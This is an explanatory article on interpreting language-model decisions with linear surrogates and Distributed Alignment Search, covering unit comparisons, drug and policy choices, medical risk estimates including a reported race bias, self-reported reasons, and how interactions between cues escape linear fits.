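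Suppose the model gave numerals more weight than units, in proportion to the size of each difference. At the boundary, it would then favour 5,000 mm over 5.1 m more strongly than 50 mm over 5.1 cm, because the numeral cue is about 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. The continuous surrogate could represent this preference with unequal weights, and it would predict boundary margins well. It scores only 0.063 there, so any such preference must be weak or level off quickly.

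### Could a model that converts units produce these scores?

A language model could convert units perfectly and still assign about the same confidence to "5 m is longer than 3 cm" as to "5 km is longer than 3 mm". The continuous Quantity Margin would fit this model poorly, as in the earlier example of a model whose margin is always +3 or −3. The signs of the two cues would fit it fairly well, because they determine the answer whenever they agree and whenever the units match. Over all examples, signs could therefore fit this model better than the continuous Quantity Margin does, even though the model uses no heuristic.

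Sasaki and colleagues included thresholds on the two lengths in metres, but these barely improved on the continuous values (0.713 instead of 0.692 over all examples, and 0.027 instead of 0.035 at the boundary). This is a poor test of exact conversion, because no sum of such features can fully express which length is longer. The study tested neither the sign of the Quantity Margin nor thresholds on it.

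The boundary examples provide a better test. Metric length units differ by a factor of at least ten, so when the units are different, the two cues can nearly cancel only if they have opposite signs. For these pairs, the signed surrogate can make only two predictions, one for when the left numeral is larger and one for when the right numeral is, and neither is much help in finding the right answer. For example, "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "110 cm or 0.9 m" have the same signs, but the right answer is 1.2 m in the first and 110 cm in the second. A perfect converter would respond to this difference, so the signs would predict almost none of its margins on such pairs.

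The boundary score of 0.763 may be weaker evidence against conversion than this reasoning suggests, because the boundary also includes pairs with the same unit. This is true of the accuracy grid and probably of the surrogate sample, whose scores are hard to explain otherwise. For 110 cm and 112 cm, the Quantity Margin is about −0.008, so a continuous surrogate predicts a margin close to zero. But the language model only has to compare two numerals and may be very confident. The sign of the numeral cue captures this confident answer, which is also correct for these pairs.

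The R² of each sign alone gives a rough estimate of how much these pairs matter. The sign of the numeral cue has an R² of 0.595 over all examples and 0.417 at the boundary. The sign of the unit cue has an R² of 0.289 over all examples and −0.734 at the boundary. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average. If all 16 ordered pairs of the four units are equally common in the sample, a quarter of the examples have matching units. At the boundary the share is probably closer to a third, because the largest differences in quantity are possible only with different units.

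Under these assumptions, the three boundary scores (numeral sign, unit sign, and both together) determine the model's average preference in each kind of pair. The model favours the larger numeral by about 1.2 standard deviations of its margins when the units match, but by only about 0.2 when they differ. These figures are reconstructed from the published scores, and Sasaki and colleagues do not report them. The second figure hardly changes if the assumed share of matching units at the boundary is somewhat higher or lower.

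If this estimate is right, the high boundary score of the signs comes mostly from questions where comparing the numerals is valid. The score still rules out the perfect converter. Such a model's margin would depend only on the Quantity Margin, so it would be no larger for close pairs with matching units than for equally close pairs with different units. The signs could then explain only about a third of the variance at the boundary, but they explain three quarters. The drop in accuracy also counts against a perfect converter, which would choose correctly even when its margin was small.

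A model could still be converting units imprecisely. It would then be confident about 110 cm and 112 cm, unsure about 110 cm and 1.2 m, and nearly always right about lengths that are far apart. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) gives some idea of how much imprecision is plausible. It trained linear probes to read the logarithm of a number from the hidden layers of the language model Mistral-7B. The probes reached an R² above 0.998 on a test set that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, but their median error was about 19 per cent for numbers in scientific papers. Since 1.2 m is only 9 per cent longer than 110 cm, a model with errors of this size would often get the comparison wrong even if it converted the units. The 19 per cent figure is only a rough guide, because the numbers in the papers were not presented as quantities to compare and a probe's error is not the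 model's own.

Imprecision alone would not explain a consistent lean towards the larger numeral when the units differ. The estimated lean is small, at 0.2 standard deviations, but if it is real, the model gives the numerals slightly too much influence. Both explanations could be partly true. A regression that included the sign of the Quantity Margin, with separate results for matching and different units, would show how much each contributes.

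### Other units and other models

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the advantage of signs over the Quantity Margin appears in four of the five unit settings.

| Unit setting | Quantity Margin, all | Signs, all | Thresholds, all | Quantity Margin, boundary | Signs, boundary | Thresholds, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric length | 0.690 | 0.817 | 0.836 | 0.022 | 0.763 | 0.749 |
| Imperial length | 0.647 | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.021 | 0.710 | 0.643 |
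| Metric mass | 0.512 | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.016 | 0.723 | 0.742 |
| Metric and imperial mass | 0.675 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.010 | 0.635 | 0.591 |
| Metric and imperial length | 0.777 | 0.703 | 0.851 | −0.057 | −0.060 | 0.303 |

The exception is the setting that mixes metric and imperial lengths. There the signs predict the margins less well than the Quantity Margin does, and they don't predict them at all at the boundary. Their partial R², the share of the baseline's unexplained variance they explain, is 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.44 in metric length and the two mass settings. Thresholds on the numeral and unit differences do better, with a partial R² of 0.35. Thresholds on each numeral and unit separately add little in metric length, but here they also predict the margins better than the signs do, with an R² of 0.819.

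One likely reason is that this setting includes some units of nearly the same size. A metre is about 9 per cent longer than a yard, which gives a unit cue of 0.04, while the cue for a kilometre and a millimetre is 6. Sign coding treats these two differences as equal. In the other settings, the closest two units are the kilogram and the pound, which differ by a factor of 2.2, so sign coding loses less information.

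The boundary score could also be lower in this setting because fewer pairs have matching units. This setting has eight units, so if it draws all 64 ordered pairs equally often, one pair in eight matches. The other settings have four units each, so with equal draws one pair in four matches. This would explain a lower score if the signs get most of their boundary score from pairs with matching units. The published results do not show how much each reason contributes.

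The order of the main families is similar in other models, but the fit is worse. Summary scores in an earlier version of the paper imply that, on metric lengths, R² is about 0.50 for the Quantity Margin and 0.69 for the signs in Qwen3-8B-Base, and about 0.48 and 0.68 in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model. With all heuristic features, R² reaches about 0.8 in both models. On metric masses, the Quantity Margin explains about a third of the variance in each model, and the signs explain about 60 per cent. The signs' lead over the Quantity Margin is therefore not limited to one small model, although a considerable part of the variance in the other two remains unexplained.

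### A causal test: Distributed Alignment Search

A cue can predict a model's margin even if the model never computes that cue, so Sasaki and colleagues also changed the model's activations, using Distributed Alignment Search. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm with intermediate variables, such as the numeral difference and the unit difference. The method then searches for parts of the activations that act like those variables.

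In the quantity study, one intervention works as follows:

1. Run the model on a base question and on two source questions. For each, record the activations of one layer at one token. They form a long list of numbers, or vector.
2. Multiply each vector by a rotation matrix, so that every new coordinate is a mixture of the original activations.
3. In the rotated base vector, replace one block of coordinates with the same block from the first source. This block should carry the numeral difference. Replace another block, for the unit difference, with the one from the second source. Leave the remaining coordinates as they are.
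4. Rotate the vector back, put it into the model in place of the original activations, and let the model finish its answer.

Suppose the base question is "5 m or 3 cm", the first source is "110 cm or 1.2 m" and the second is "7 mm or 2 km". The first source has a numeral cue of +1.96 and the second has a unit cue of −6. Their sum is −4.04, which favours the right-hand quantity. If the two blocks carry these differences, the model should now answer "3 cm", although it would normally choose "5 m". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions after which the model gives the answer the proposed algorithm predicts.

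The rotation is necessary because a variable may not have its own neuron. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons compute 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and the output is "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. For the inputs 0 and 1, the neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94, so the sum is 0.60 and the output is "false". If the first neuron carried the first input, replacing its value with 0.60, the value it has for the inputs 1 and 1, would change the output to "true". But the sum is then only 1.54, so the output stays "false". After a rotation by 20 degrees, each coordinate equals one of the inputs. Swapping the first coordinate then gives a sum of 1.88, and the output becomes "true".

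In a language model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so the method starts from an initial rotation and adjusts it step by step to make the model's answers after the interventions match the predicted ones. Sasaki and colleagues used 20,000 interventions to learn the rotation and 1,000 others to test it. Half of the interventions should change the model's answer and half should leave it the same, so chance accuracy is 0.5.

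The effect was strongest at the last token of the second quantity's unit, the first point at which the model has all the input it needs for the comparison. There, accuracy for the numeral and unit differences exceeded 0.9 in many middle layers. The researchers ran the same test with two alternative sets of variables: the two lengths on a common scale, and the four separate values for the numerals and units. Both were more accurate than chance but less accurate than the differences in every layer reported. The order was the same in other models, in all five unit settings and with a second prompt wording.

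In each test, the blocks together contained 1,024 coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) points out that researchers using the original method must find the right number by trial, and proposes a version that learns it. Sasaki and colleagues instead repeated the test with 256, 512 and 2,048 coordinates, and the differences remained ahead.

This is better evidence than the surrogates provide that the model uses information about numerals and units in a form that can be changed separately. It is much weaker evidence that the model uses rough heuristics. The predicted answer after an intervention depends on whether the exact numeral difference and the exact unit difference add up to more than zero, which is the correct rule for comparing quantities, applied to a mixture of two questions. The test did not use the signs of the differences as variables, although signs performed far better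 than continuous values in the surrogates. Exact differences and signs predict the same answer for most pairs that are far apart, so high accuracy does not show which the model follows.

The comparison may also be unfair to the common-scale lengths. The researchers chose the token where the numeral and unit differences had the strongest effect, and compared all three sets of variables there. A model that converted the first length to metres might hold the result at an earlier token, such as the first unit. A fairer test would choose the best token for each set of variables separately, or intervene on the two lengths at different tokens.

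A block that behaves like a difference may also contain something else. Geiger and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The method found a block that appeared, with 100 per cent accuracy, to represent whether one word implies the other. Closer analysis showed that the block could be split into two parts that represented the two words. In the quantity study, a block of 512 coordinates could likewise contain the two numerals instead of their difference, because replacing both numerals would have the same effect on the answer as replacing their difference. The lower accuracy with four separate values is some evidence against this possibility, but that test is also harder, since it requires combining pieces from four source questions and separating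 the left numeral from the right.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that perfect accuracy for every variable would mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in the proposed algorithm and in the network. An accuracy above 0.9 on a sample of interventions is high, but the algorithm could still predict the wrong answer in up to one case in ten. The overall accuracy does not show whether these failures are concentrated near the boundary, where they would matter a great deal for deciding between exact and rough comparison.

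### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Sasaki and colleagues say that their linear surrogates may miss interactions among cues, as well as more complex strategies. The comparison of matching and different units suggests one interaction to look for, because the numeral cue may affect the model's choices more when the units match.

Distributed Alignment Search, as they use it, is similarly restricted because it looks for each variable in a linear subspace, meaning a set of directions in the activations that a rotation can separate from the rest. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form that allows any learnable invertible function in place of the rotation. The method might need such a function to find a variable that the model stores along a curve. Finding a subspace also does not identify which parts of the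 network compute the variable, and the researchers do not claim to have found a unique mechanism.

Their results also concern short answers to a single comparison. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, may convert 110 cm to 1.1 m and then compare 1.1 with 1.2. The relevant information would then be spread over many generated tokens, and neither the surrogates nor the interventions at the second unit would capture it directly.

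## What have surrogates shown about other decisions of language models?

A simple rule gives the right answer to whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m. Researchers have also fitted surrogates to decisions that have no such rule, including which of two drugs is better and how likely a patient is to have a heart attack. Nobody knows in advance what the weights should be for these decisions, so the weights are the main result.

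### Choices between drugs, policies and software

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* tested language models mainly on choices of drugs, policies and software. For drugs, the model had to pick the one that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years, given low, medium or high levels of efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model replied with its choice and the single attribute that mattered most for that choice. The study used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with little or no reasoning before the answer and then with more, which makes eight settings.

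The surrogate was a logistic regression on the four attribute differences, fitted separately for each setting and theme. It predicted 80.4 per cent of the held-out choices. Its accuracy ranged from 64.6 per cent, for the reasoning version of Ministral on software, to 89.0 per cent, for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning on policies. A rule that gives every attribute the same weight predicted 69.2 per cent overall, and a rule that counts the attributes on which each option is ahead predicted 63.4 per cent.

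Most of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable. The models answered each test problem twelve times (four versions of the prompt, three answers each), and any two of these answers favoured the same option only 73.3 per cent of the time. With that much variation, a predictor that makes one prediction per problem can be right at most about 84 per cent of the time. The surrogate could do slightly better, because its constant term can capture a preference for whichever option has the label A, but a more complicated formula could not be much more accurate.

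### Does the model name the attribute that drives its choice?

The study also uses the surrogate to work out which attribute was decisive in each choice. An attribute's contribution is its weight times the difference between the options. The "driver" is the attribute that contributes most towards the option that the surrogate predicts. Here is an example with invented weights:

| Attribute | Weight | Difference (A minus B) | Contribution |
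|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Safety | 1.2 | −2 | −2.4 |
| Durability | 0.8 | +2 | +1.6 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

The contributions add up to +1.2, so the surrogate predicts A with a probability of 77 per cent. Durability contributes the most in favour of A. Efficacy has a larger weight, but A is only one level ahead on it. Safety has the largest contribution overall, but it favours B.

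The attribute the model named matched the surrogate's driver in 61.0 per cent of cases. This figure is hard to interpret without correcting for the surrogate's errors, which the paper does not do. When the surrogate predicts the wrong option, as it does about one time in five, its driver is an attribute that counts against the model's actual choice, so the model is unlikely to give it as a reason. If models never do, the agreement in the 80.4 per cent of cases that the surrogate predicts correctly is 61.0 / 80.4, or about 76 per cent.

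However, agreement by chance is also high. If all levels are equally common, each option is ahead on exactly one attribute in 24 per cent of the problems. In those problems, a model that names any attribute in favour of its choice automatically matches the driver. By a rough calculation, picking at random among the attributes in favour of the choice would match the driver about two times in three. The average self-report therefore seems only modestly better than chance.

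Individual results varied widely around this average. GPT-5-mini with more reasoning named the driver in 85.2 per cent of its policy choices. GPT-5-nano with little reasoning named it in only 36.8 per cent of its software choices, although the surrogate predicted 86.5 per cent of those choices.

In some disagreements, the two largest contributions are also nearly equal, like those of efficacy and durability in the table. The study therefore sorted cases by the gap between the two largest contributions, this time taking the driver from the option the model actually chose. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0 per cent of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps and in 11.0 per cent of cases in the quarter with the largest.

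### Irrelevant attributes and occlusion

Two control versions of the drugs theme replaced durability with an attribute that should not matter, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. Models named the irrelevant attribute in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of cases, and it was the surrogate's driver in 1.1 to 1.6 per cent. So an irrelevant attribute rarely appears decisive in the surrogate, at least when the other three attributes clearly matter. The controls are less informative about small weights, because an attribute can affect many choices without ever contributing the most.

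In an occlusion test, the study either deleted an attribute from the prompt or set it to medium for both options, then checked whether the model's choice changed. It ran the test in three settings, one per theme, each with a different model. Occluding attributes with larger weights generally changed more choices. When Ministral chose software, for example, reliability had 38 per cent of the total weight and produced 37 per cent of the total effect of setting attributes to medium.

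The most informative cases are the 314 in which the model named one attribute and the surrogate pointed to another.

| Intervention | Choice changed when applied to the surrogate's driver | Choice changed when applied to the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute deleted | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to medium for both | 59.6% | 30.6% |

Some choices would have changed even without the intervention, because the models often give different answers when asked the same question again, but this affects both columns equally. The surrogate identified the more influential attribute more often than the model's own report did. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the interventions produced new inputs for which the weights could have made wrong predictions.

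### A lookup table in place of the sum

In the additive surrogate, a one-level lead in safety is worth the same whatever the other attributes are. An appendix tests this by replacing the sum with a table that has an entry for every combination of the four differences:

P(A) = (k + λp₀) / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of training answers for the combination, k is how many of them were A, and p₀ is the prediction of an additive surrogate with separate weights for one-level and two-level gaps. A larger constant λ moves the table entry closer to p₀. With p₀ = 0.7 and λ = 10, a combination whose six training answers were all A has an entry of 13/16, or 0.81. For a combination without training answers, the entry is p₀.

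| Surrogate | Held-out choices predicted | Agreement with the named attribute | Held-out error (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, one weight per attribute | 80.4% | 61.0% | 1.207 |
| Sum, separate weights for one-level and two-level gaps | 80.5% | 60.9% | 1.195 |
| Lookup table | 80.6% | 60.5% | 1.204 |

Almost nothing changed. The table builds on the sum with separate weights, so the test for interactions is to compare those two, and the table had a slightly higher error. In the three main themes, the table gave the same driver as the simple sum in 92.9 per cent of cases.

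This makes large interactions among the four differences unlikely, but the test is not very sensitive. There are 4,800 training answers per setting and theme, and 464 possible combinations in which each option is ahead on something, so each combination has about ten answers, from fewer than two different problems on average. With so little data, the table mostly falls back on the additive prediction.

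The lookup table also records only the difference between two drugs' levels, not the levels themselves. Suppose a model rejects any drug with low safety. The difference between low and medium safety would then affect its choice much more than the difference between medium and high, but both share an entry because each is a difference of one. A model could plausibly choose drugs this way, and the table would mostly hide it by averaging the two cases.

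### Medical risk estimates

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, fitted surrogates to numerical estimates instead of choices. They simulated 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors for cardiovascular disease and described each patient in a short text. They then asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, to estimate each patient's ten-year risk. They asked each question ten times and fitted an ordinary linear regression to the answers.

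The simulation drew every risk factor independently, which avoided correlated cues but produced some patients with combinations of values that a doctor would rarely see.

The weights below are in percentage points of ten-year risk, rescaled where the original unit is inconvenient.

| Change in the patient | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | +14.6 | +8.3 | +4.9 |
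| Chronic kidney disease | +12.4 | +5.0 | +5.3 |
| Ten more years of age | +7.8 | +6.3 | +6.2 |
| Current smoker instead of non-smoker | +5.4 | +6.1 | +2.6 |
| Waist-hip ratio higher by 0.1 | +0.04 | +0.39 | −0.03 |
| Uric acid higher by 1 mg/dL | +0.035 | +0.053 | −0.046 |

Han and colleagues highlight the last two rows, waist-hip ratio and uric acid. Both factors raise the risk of cardiovascular disease according to the medical literature, but Gemini's weights for them are negative. The researchers describe the weight for waist-hip ratio as statistically insignificant and the weight for uric acid as an inverse relationship that the model has learned.

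The uric acid result looks weak too. The effect is about 0.05 percentage points, and its confidence interval (−0.071 to −0.021) appears to have been calculated as if the ten answers per patient were independent. But the researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, and in their published example three answers to the same question are identical. If the ten answers are nearly identical, the interval should be about three times as wide and would include zero. The large differences between the models, such as in the weight of diabetes, are not in doubt.

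The surrogates explained between 68.3 and 87.6 per cent of the variance in the models' estimates. The researchers calculated these figures on the same patients they used for fitting, but held-out figures would hardly differ because there were so many patients and so few weights. A surrogate that fits this well can still be badly wrong for particular patients. For example, the published weights of the surrogate for GPT-4 give a predicted risk of roughly −13 per cent for a healthy 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a blood pressure of 110/70 and normal blood values.

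A risk cannot be negative, so GPT-4's estimates must level off near zero, while the surrogate's sum can keep falling. The effect of one risk factor on GPT-4's estimates must therefore depend on the others. But the surrogate always adds 14.6 points for diabetes, whether the patient's risk without it is 2 or 40 per cent.

Han and colleagues also tested the surrogates on 357,113 real people from the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. The three surrogates had a C-index of 0.732 to 0.740, slightly above the 0.726 of an established clinical formula. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of people in which the one who fell ill sooner had the higher predicted risk. This test compares the surrogates with actual illness rather than with the language models, so it does not measure fidelity. The C-index also depends only on how people are ranked, so a negative predicted risk does not by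 itself lower the score.

### Race in kidney and lung estimates

In another experiment, the same models had to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, given the patient's age, sex, race and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A standard equation from 2009 multiplied its estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. The medical profession has since rejected this adjustment, and an equation from 2021 leaves race out.

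Both equations multiply their terms, so the researchers fitted the logarithm of each model's estimate, and each weight in that regression converts to a factor on the original scale. The factor for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini. GPT-4's estimates were about 15 per cent higher for Black patients than for White patients with the same age, sex and creatinine, and Claude's were about 23 per cent higher. An overestimate can delay the diagnosis of kidney disease. These racial differences are the most convincing result in the study because they are large and race varied independently of everything else in the simulation.

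The factor is an average, though, and the regression does not show whether it is the same for men and women or for healthy and diseased kidneys. In an experiment on lung function, the researchers fitted separate regressions for men and women. GPT-4 estimated the lung capacity of Black men to be 0.013 litres lower than White men's, but for women the gap was 0.162 litres, about twelve times as large. A single weight for race across both sexes would have hidden this difference.

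Han and colleagues did not set out to test for interactions, but their separate regressions for each sex reveal some. The kidney regression includes an interaction between sex and creatinine because the clinical equation has it, while the cardiovascular regression includes none. Han and colleagues say that linear regression explained the models' knowledge sufficiently for their topics, which is hard to reconcile with the negative risks.

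### A surrogate built on the model's own reasons

LAMP, the local method of Chen and colleagues, takes its features from the reasons the language model gives for a classification. It asks the model for reasons ten times and condenses the resulting 50 into five. It then queries the model 50 times with altered importance weights, each time instructing it to judge the text by these reasons and weights. A good fit shows that the model's stated probability follows the weights in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the same reasons produced the original classification.

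The fit was modest on average and depended on how confident the model was. On film reviews, the R² for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.58 where the model's probability was between 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.26 where it was closer to 0 or 1. The other models and datasets showed the same pattern, though often less strongly. Chen and colleagues describe an S-shaped surface, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

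They argue that the low scores at the ends come from flatness rather than curvature, which is possible. Suppose the model's answers contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the changes in the weights move the probability by a standard deviation of 0.04, a perfect linear surrogate has an R² of 0.8. If they move it by only 0.01, R² falls to 0.2, although the relationship is just as linear. Over a wider range, the S-shape is itself nonlinear. Using log-odds instead of probabilities would remove much of this nonlinearity, as it does in logistic regression.

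To keep the surrogate local, LAMP limits how far the weights may move. A large range lets the curvature of the surface distort the fit, while a small one leaves too few usable points. Chen and colleagues balance the two errors with the formula

δ* = (9dσ² / (n‖H‖²))^(1/(4+d))

where d is the number of reasons, n the number of queries, σ² the variance of the noise, and ‖H‖ the overall size of the curvature. With five reasons, the exponent is one ninth, so the limit reacts only weakly: four times the curvature makes it about 27 per cent smaller. Discarding points beyond the limit raised R² by between 0.01 and 0.16.

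As a further check, the researchers had the models rewrite each text so that it expressed slightly different weights. The surrogates' predictions for the rewritten texts correlated with the models' probabilities at 0.70 to 0.99. Much of this correlation may come from differences between the original texts. A clearly positive review stays positive after light rewriting, so using the original text's probability as the prediction would also correlate well.

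LAMP comes close to measuring interactions. To estimate the curvature H, it fits a second regression that includes the square of each weight and the product of every pair of weights. These products are interaction terms, but Chen and colleagues use them only to set the range and do not report their size. Five reasons give ten products, and 50 noisy answers are probably too few to estimate them reliably for a single text.

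They do report a general test of linearity, the Harvey–Collier test, which checks whether the surrogate's errors drift in one direction as data points are added. It found no significant departure from linearity in 466 of 529 surrogates. This is weak evidence against interactions, because the product of two weights that vary independently around their starting values averages about zero and so causes little drift.

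### Weights that the researchers chose themselves

In all these studies, nobody knows which weights the model uses, if it uses any. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained weights into the models first in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between flats that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. They drew five random weights between −100 and +100 for each character and computed which option had the larger weighted sum. Then they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices per character, without showing the models the weights.

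After training, the models made 50 new choices per character. The weights that a logistic regression estimated from these choices correlated with the original ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

These correlations are high enough to show that training and regression together preserve most of the pattern, but they don't show how accurate the regression is on its own. A correlation of 0.84 could mean the model learned the weights imperfectly and the regression measured them well, or the reverse. The regression can also only approximate five weights from 50 choices. Running it on 50 choices computed directly from the original weights would show how much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from the regression.

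Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing for a character. The reported weights correlated with the recovered ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the same models reported weights that were almost unrelated to the recovered ones (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats does not explain the result. The researchers then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

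Any noise in the recovered weights makes these reports look less accurate than they are. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* has the same problem, because when a model's stated reason differs from the factor the surrogate identifies as driving the choice, either one may be wrong. Plunkett and colleagues used random weights, which at least rules out the possibility that the models' reports match the surrogates only because both reflect ordinary preferences.

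The study did not test for interactions. The model was trained on choices generated by a weighted sum, so the study shows that a linear surrogate can find additive weights when the intended rule is additive. A harder test would train a model on a rule with a known interaction, such as one where ceiling height counts only in large flats, and then check the regression's results. Including an interaction for every pair of attributes would add ten terms to the five weights, and 50 choices per character would be too few to estimate them well.

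## What does a linear surrogate miss when cues interact?

Suppose a language model answers a sample of questions about two lengths, the left always in centimetres and the right in either centimetres or metres. The model compares the numerals when the units match, and otherwise picks the length in metres. Its log-probability margin is +2 when it favours the left-hand length and −2 when it favours the right-hand one. Two cues determine the answer. The first, x₁, is +1 if the left numeral is larger and −1 if it is smaller. The second, x₂, is +1 if the units match and −1 if they differ.

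| x₁ (left numeral larger) | x₂ (units match) | Margin | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

If the four combinations are equally common, the best additive surrogate is −1 + x₁ + x₂. It predicts every choice correctly, but its prediction of the margin is off by 1 every time. One more term removes all the errors:

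margin = −1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

The product x₁x₂ is the interaction term. The main effect of x₁ is 2, but its weight is 1, because x₁ changes by two when it goes from −1 to +1.

### Any output as a sum of products

O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that a formula of this kind exists for every function of two-valued cues, and that there is only one:

f(x) = Σ_S c_S × (product of the cues in S)

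The sum, called the Fourier or Walsh expansion, runs over all subsets S of the cues. With three cues, it has a constant, three single-cue terms, three pair terms and one triple term. The coefficient for S is the average, over all combinations of cue values, of the output times the product of the cues in S. For x₁x₂ in the example, the products in the four rows are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the coefficient is (2 + 2 + 2 − 2) / 4 = 1.

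With two cues, the coefficient of the pair is also a quarter of a difference between differences. Reversing the numerals shifts the margin by 4 when the units match and by 0 when they differ, so the coefficient is 1. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar difference to pairs of words, comparing a model's output for the full text with its output after blanking one word, the other, or both. The words in an idiom like "break a leg" should interact strongly, since the idiom's meaning is not the sum of their meanings. In the early language model BERT, words from the same fixed expression interacted more than the average pair. In GPT-2, this held only when the two words were further apart and further from the word the model was predicting.

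The expansion also divides the output's variance among its terms. When all combinations are equally likely, every product averages zero and no two products correlate. For instance, x₁ times x₁x₂ is x₂, which averages zero. The variance of the output is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant's, which is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 in the example.

Bun (2022), in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, shows that the best linear approximation keeps the coefficients of the single cues exactly as they are. Moving one of these weights by d adds d² to the mean squared error, and the error that remains is the sum of the squared coefficients left out. This gives

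best linear R² = (sum of c² over single cues) / (sum of c² over all subsets except the empty one)

For the example, the result is 2/3. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) split a language model's log-odds in the same way and attributed 87.3 per cent of the variance to single cues. However, this share can range from 0 to 100 per cent.

### Four simple rules

In the following table, a cue is +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. The output is +1 if the rule's condition holds and −1 otherwise.

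| Rule | Expansion | Best linear R² |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two cues is present (exclusive-or) | −x₁x₂ | 0 |
| Both of two cues are present | −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ | 2/3 |
| All three cues are present | −¾ + ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃) | 3/7 |
| Most of three cues are present | ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃ | 3/4 |

The opening example follows the second rule, with all its coefficients doubled.

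The result for "all present" has a simple general form. The expression

(1 + x₁)/2 × (1 + x₂)/2 × … × (1 + x_k)/2

equals 1 if all k cues are present and 0 otherwise. Multiplied out, it contains every product of cues with the same coefficient, so the variance splits equally among the 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty subsets. Only k of these are single cues, so the best linear R² is k/(2ᵏ − 1). It falls quickly, from 2/3 for two cues and 3/7 for three to 5/31, or 16 per cent, for five. With ten cues it is about 1 per cent. The same formula holds for "at least one of k cues is present", which is the same rule with presence and absence exchanged.

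A surrogate with an R² of 1 per cent can still predict most choices correctly. With ten cues, the condition holds for only one combination in 1,024, so a surrogate that always predicts −1 is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

The majority rule has no pairwise terms, so adding all three pairs to the regression would not improve the fit. The missing quarter of the variance comes from the three-way interaction. The additive surrogate predicts ±1.5 when all three cues agree and ±0.5 when they are split, but the actual output is always ±1. With five cues, the linear share of the variance drops to 0.70, and as the number of cues grows, it approaches 2/π, or about 0.64.

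For every rule in the table except exclusive-or, some weighted sum of the cues has the right sign for every combination of them. A linear surrogate can therefore match all of a model's choices even when the cues interact strongly in their effect on the margins. For exclusive-or, the best linear surrogate predicts zero for every combination, so it gives no information about the choice.

### A cue with zero weight that always matters

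Exclusive-or may look like a logician's puzzle, but a very ordinary pair of questions has the same structure. Suppose half of a sample asks "Which is larger?" and the other half "Which is smaller?", with both lengths in centimetres. Let x₁ be +1 if the left numeral is larger, and x₂ be +1 if the question asks for the larger length. A model that is always right, with a constant margin of 2 in favour of its answer, has

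margin = 2x₁x₂

Reversing the numerals changes the answer to every question in the sample. It shifts the margin by +4 for one wording and by −4 for the other, so its main effect and its weight are both zero. The wording also gets a weight of zero. Neither more data nor finer thresholds would change these weights. Sasaki and colleagues used both wordings to measure accuracy but fitted their surrogates only to questions about the larger quantity, so this particular cancellation cannot affect their weights.

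Complete cancellation is probably rare, and partial cancellation is easier to overlook. If a cue shifts the margin by +3 in one context and by −1 in another equally common context, its main effect is +1, so it looks like a weak cue with a consistent direction.

O'Donnell's "selection function" is a different case, in which one cue decides which of two others counts. Imagine a model that chooses between two drugs by efficacy if the illness is severe and by safety if it is mild. Let x₁ be −1 for a severe illness and +1 for a mild one, and let x₂ and x₃ show which drug is ahead on efficacy and on safety. Then

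choice = ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂ + ½x₁x₃

The best linear surrogate has an R² of 1/2. It gives efficacy and safety equal weights and gives severity zero weight. The model does not balance efficacy against safety for any patient, but someone who read these weights as a description of the model would conclude that it does, and that it ignores how ill the patient is.

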